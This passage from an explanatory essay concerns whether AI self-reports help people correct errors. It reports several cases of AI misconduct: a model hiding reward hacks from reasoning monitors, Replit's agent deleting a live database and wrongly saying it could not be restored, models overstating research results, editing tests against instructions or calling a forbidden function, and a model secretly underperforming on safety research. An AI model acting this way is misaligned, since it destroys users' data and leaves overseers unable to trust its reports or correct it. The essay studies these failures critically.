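A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning became. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, of which the model mentioned 89 and hid 11. If hacks rose by 26%, the model mentioned about 80 of the 126 at the end and hid about 46. Hidden hacks had roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones had fallen by only about a tenth. Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had dropped by more than half. These numbers are only illustrative, because the 26% comes from features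 of the solutions and not from a count of hacks.

Google also looked at a comparable run with the model's reasoning hidden, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it more likely that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run, though comparing two runs can't rule out other differences between them as the cause.

In OpenAI's experiment the reports got better while the behaviour got worse, and in Google's both got worse. A change in how openly a model reports its shortcuts is therefore poor evidence of a change in how often it takes them. The model in Google's run had learned to write less about hacking, so its silence doesn't show that it had lost access to what it was doing. It might still have reported a hack if asked.

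### Failures in use

Outside the laboratory, a system's false report can stop people from correcting an easily fixable error. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. It then told him that the database couldn't be restored. He tried anyway, and the restoration worked.

The agent's claim was about Replit's software, not its own processing, so better introspection might not have helped. It may not have known that the data was recoverable. But if the agent had sensed and reported doubt, Lemkin would have had a good reason to check. Instead, the correction depended on Lemkin not taking the agent's word for it.

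Plenty of feedback doesn't guarantee progress either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

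The experiments could show the models that a method wasn't working well, but not what to try instead. The models mostly failed to think of better methods, and an honest model might have made as little progress. Overstating the results could still have slowed them further, because a researcher who thinks a weak result is strong has less reason to keep looking. It could certainly mislead anyone who read the write-up without checking the data.

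#### When the system isn't trying to correct

All the arguments for correction without introspection assume that the system uses its error signals to do the task better. *Breaking Bad* (2026) examined a signal in models' activations that represents a task going badly. In one experiment, models received programming tasks that they couldn't complete honestly because the tests contradicted each other. The right response was to report the contradiction, but some models edited the tests even though they had been told not to.

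The signal rose as Qwen, one of the models, came closer to cheating. It peaked just after the first edit to the tests, while the model was still reasoning about changing them, and then fell. In another experiment, Qwen could call a forbidden function that returned the answer. The signal again rose before Qwen cheated and was higher than in runs where it didn't cheat, but only five runs involved cheating. An internal signal that something is wrong can therefore come before a shortcut as well as before a correction. If the model edits a test until it passes, the outside feedback no longer shows a problem.

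In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse on some safety research without saying so. A signal that the work was poor might not have led the model to improve it, because lack of ability wasn't the only problem. A person reading the results might not see that the model could have done better, and would need to compare them with similar work or get an honest report from the model to find out.

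Accurate self-reports matter most when nobody has a test for an error or the system has found a way around the test, because other people may then have no sign that anything needs correcting. An honest report could provide that sign. A statement such as "I changed the tests" or "I didn't try my best on this" would often be enough, without any description of the model's activations. But the model would have to be willing to make that statement, and greater introspective access wouldn't by itself make it willing.

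These cases can't show how much more helpful accurate self-reports would have been, because none of them compares a system that reports on itself accurately with an otherwise identical one that doesn't. Replit's agent might have deleted the database even with excellent self-knowledge, and Epoch AI's models might have failed even if their write-ups had been fully honest. The cases also don't show how common such failures are, because people publicise dramatic mistakes more than routine corrections, and nobody can count failures that people don't detect and the system doesn't report.
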